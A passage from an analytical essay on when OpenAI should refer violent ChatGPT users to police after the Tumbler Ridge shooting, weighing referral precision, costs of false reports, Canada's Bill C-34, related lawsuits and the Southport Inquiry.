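| Time from the first flag to the referral | Whether warnings of imminent attacks arrive in time |
| Date and wording of each change to the criteria | Whether a change in the bar caused a change in the count |

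OpenAI could publish all of these figures without revealing its detectors' thresholds, and some would become useful quickly. If the police found 10 serious plans among 200 referrals, the measured precision would be 5%, and allowing for chance, the true precision would lie between about 2% and 9%. That range is narrow enough to compare with a bar of 0.5%. The fifth row's figure would take much longer to become useful, because attacks are rare and eight months passed between the ban and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

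OpenAI can't find out by itself what its referrals to the police led to. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police so that information would reach them faster. Those contacts would be more useful if the police also used them to tell OpenAI the outcome of each referral.

### What a false referral costs

OpenAI staff who opposed more referrals worried about the distress to a young person and their family when officers turn up unannounced, according to Mint. That is a serious harm, but if the Brazilian farmer is innocent, his 54 days in custody harmed him many times more than a brief visit would have. The same conversation could lead to a welfare check in one country and imprisonment in another, so the harm of a false referral relative to a missed threat depends on how the local police respond. OpenAI's April post describes a single standard, but a company with users worldwide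 arguably needs a higher threshold where the police are more dangerous to the people it reports.

Telling the police about some users can also harm users whom OpenAI never reports. Someone frightened by their own thoughts about hurting others may tell ChatGPT what they would tell nobody else, and it can then direct them towards help. If they expect the police to read the conversation, they may say nothing. This harm is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no record.

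It would also be a mistake to count the deterrence of users as a harm of each referral, because deterrence depends on what users believe about the policy, and the 200th referral of a quarter hardly changes that. A clear public explanation of what OpenAI reports might reassure users more than a somewhat higher threshold would.

The third drawback is that the police have less time for real threats if companies send them too many weak reports. Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, made this argument to the Southport Inquiry, which is examining the murder of three girls at a dance class in England in 2024. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports his view that it would be impractical to refer to the police every comment and video that YouTube removes for hate speech.

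Rawle was probably right about that, but he was talking about everything that breaks a content rule. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter come to about two a day worldwide. The company sends the US child-protection centre about 700 reports a day, although that centre exists to sort them before the police see them. The risk of overloading the police is therefore a weak argument against OpenAI's present rate of referral, though it would be a strong one against a law that made companies report every account they ban for violent content.

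The expected-cost rule allows a lower threshold for responses that do less harm than a call to the police. OpenAI can already notify parents when a linked teenager's account breaks its rules on violent threats (Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). In April it also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for times when they may need support. A parent doesn't have a police officer's authority to search a house for someone else's weapons, but may know at once whether a story about a shooting is only a story. These options can also hurt people, such as a teenager with a violent parent.

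### Parliament's say

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission and put duties on social media, chatbot and other online services. The bill had not yet become law on 19 October, when the House of Commons received the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights. Officials told reporters in June that passing the bill could take a year and setting up the commission another 18 months, so the commission may not be working until about the end of 2028.

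The bill mainly deals with violent users by having chatbots refer them to a crisis service. According to a summary on the legal commentary website Mondaq, if a user expresses an intention to do something that could cause death or serious injury, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately, then direct the user to a suitable service where they can reach a human being. Neither step requires anyone to tell the police.

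Each social media company would have to give the commission a digital safety plan that includes its "criteria and processes, if any" for telling the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm. The plan would also have to include statistics on the notifications the company made. The words "if any" mean that a company could comply by stating that it has no such process.

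Chatbot companies would have to submit safety plans too. The bill would help an outsider judge OpenAI's referrals only if those plans must contain the same criteria and statistics. If they do, the commission could obtain many of the figures in the table and enforce this with penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater. The commission would still not set the threshold for telling the police. That may be wise, since the constitutional statement lists protection from unreasonable searches by the state among the rights the bill engages. A company's scanning looks more like a police search the more closely a government dictates which private conversations the company must hand over.

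### The courts' say

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in California in April 2026, and thirty more plaintiffs followed on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school district sued on 21 September to recover public spending, including on policing, health care and a replacement school. By November there were 41 suits.

Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, identifies eight claims in the province's complaint. The first, that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police, relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case about a psychotherapist whose patient had killed a woman after talking in therapy about his plan. California's Supreme Court held that therapists can owe a duty to protect the people their patients threaten. Sharma notes that no court has decided whether such a duty extends to an AI company.

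In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. It argued that the duty doesn't apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports OpenAI's other arguments, including that the US Constitution's free speech guarantee protects conversations with chatbots. The article also says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

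There are good reasons to treat OpenAI differently from a therapist. A therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding. OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers, and many of the company's hundreds of millions of users write fiction. At that scale, a rule that suits a therapist with a few dozen patients could produce an enormous number of false alerts. These reasons are strongest when only software has seen a conversation. Once about a dozen employees have read a user's conversations and argued about them, the company's position is closer to a therapist's, though it still can't question the user.

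The fact that no message named the school also helps OpenAI's case less than it seems to. Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar discussed schools and shopping malls with ChatGPT as possible targets. OpenAI's new criteria no longer require a user to name a target, so the company seems to accept that the lack of one shouldn't by itself rule out telling the police.

A court that recognised the duty would in effect set a threshold, but from a biased sample. Judges and juries see the conversations that came before a massacre, and almost never the similar ones that no violence followed. A company that feared being held liable would report too many users, as a bank reports too many customers when it fears a fine for each launderer it misses. People reported wrongly could also sue, but their losses would usually be smaller and harder to prove.

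The litigation could also discourage companies from looking for threats. British Columbia also alleges negligent undertaking, meaning that OpenAI publicly took on the task of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. If companies are liable only for threats they looked for, they can limit their liability by no longer looking. Bill C-34 would leave that option open because, according to Mondaq, it generally wouldn't require companies to search for harmful content. A duty to monitor with reasonable care would remove this incentive, but it would also increase surveillance.

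On 17 December, the judge will hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia and a request by the Wall Street Journal's publisher to open sealed records. OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed because it says releasing it could harm the police investigation. The province and school district say this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and propose removing only sensitive material. The messages that reviewers had in June 2025 would be the most useful for judging the referral decision. Later messages are relevant to whether detection failed, but judging the June decision by them would make it look worse than it was.

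### The Southport Inquiry's say

Britain's Southport Inquiry can only recommend changes. Its second phase is looking at how the authorities should manage people fixated on violence and whether to monitor young people's internet use more closely. Its chairman, Sir Adrian Fulford, has already concluded that online behaviour can be "an effective predictor" of what someone will do offline (Henrys, in *Online safety to come under scrutiny*).

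That may be true of some behaviour, but an inquiry that starts from a murderer's browsing history can't show it without finding out how many others looked at the same material and harmed nobody. The same problem affects a list that the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism gave the inquiry. It contains over 30 cases of people using AI to prepare or carry out violence, which the group connects with more than 70 deaths (Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026)). Fishman replied that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because it is the most widely used chatbot. Neither he nor the group gave a total to compare the cases with.

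A referral can save lives only if somebody acts on it. Axel Rudakubana, the Southport killer, had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's anti-terrorism programme, and the inquiry's first phase found that the authorities could and should have stopped him.

### Testing the positions without hindsight

A fair test judges each possible owner of the threshold by what it could have known and done in June 2025. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today doesn't meet that standard, because everyone who now reads the file knows what happened next. The company could check its claim by mixing the June conversations with perhaps 100 others that reached the same stage, removing identifying details, and giving them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. The new criteria would look sensible if the reviewers referred Van Rootselaar and 9 others, but referring all 101 would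 show only that they now report everyone.

The developer's main advantage is that it has information that others lack. In June 2025, nobody outside OpenAI could have read the messages. But some of the people at OpenAI who had read them wanted to refer the case to the police, and the company's leaders did not.

OpenAI also lacked facts that the police had. According to Financial Express, officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had at one point removed firearms from it. Suppose her messages alone suggested a 0.1% chance of an attack, and the police record raised that estimate tenfold. The combined estimate would be about 1%, which is above the 0.5% bar that the messages alone did not reach.

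Like the argument for giving hospitals a say as deployers, this supports giving a say to whoever knows the local facts. Here that would be the police, who receive the alerts and know how many they can follow up. But the police don't bear the loss of privacy. OpenAI also couldn't have known which of its users had a police record without sending the police many more names, mostly of people the police had never heard of.

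A referral might not have prevented the shooting, though nobody can know. The police already knew of the household, and the attack was still eight months away. In October 2026, the FBI arrested a person accused of conspiring with Van Rootselaar over private Discord messages in the six months before the attack. The accused has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is right, much of the planning happened after June, where OpenAI could not see it.

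An outside overseer would not have read the account in time either. But it could have asked earlier why a company with hundreds of millions of users referred only 15 to 30 a year to the police, and what had happened to the people its staff had argued about. Those questions might have led OpenAI to adopt the looser criteria sooner. Canada's commission, however, would be created after a massacre, so it would face strong pressure to count only missed attacks and would have to resist that pressure from the start.

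Dividing the decision would have produced a written record, which the dispute over June 2025 most obviously lacks. OpenAI would have had to write down the criteria, the reviewers' recommendation and the name of the person who rejected it. A court could then quickly settle whether public relations staff overruled the investigators. The police would have supplied the results of earlier referrals, and an overseer would have set limits on R.

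Even then, someone would have had to estimate a probability for the account. A dozen employees who disagreed about calling the police might have given estimates anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and at R = 200 those two figures lead to opposite decisions. Reviewers can learn to make such estimates only by finding out how earlier cases ended. OpenAI's staff had few results to learn from when they made 15 to 30 referrals a year. With 200 a quarter, they could have enough within a year if the police tell them what they found.
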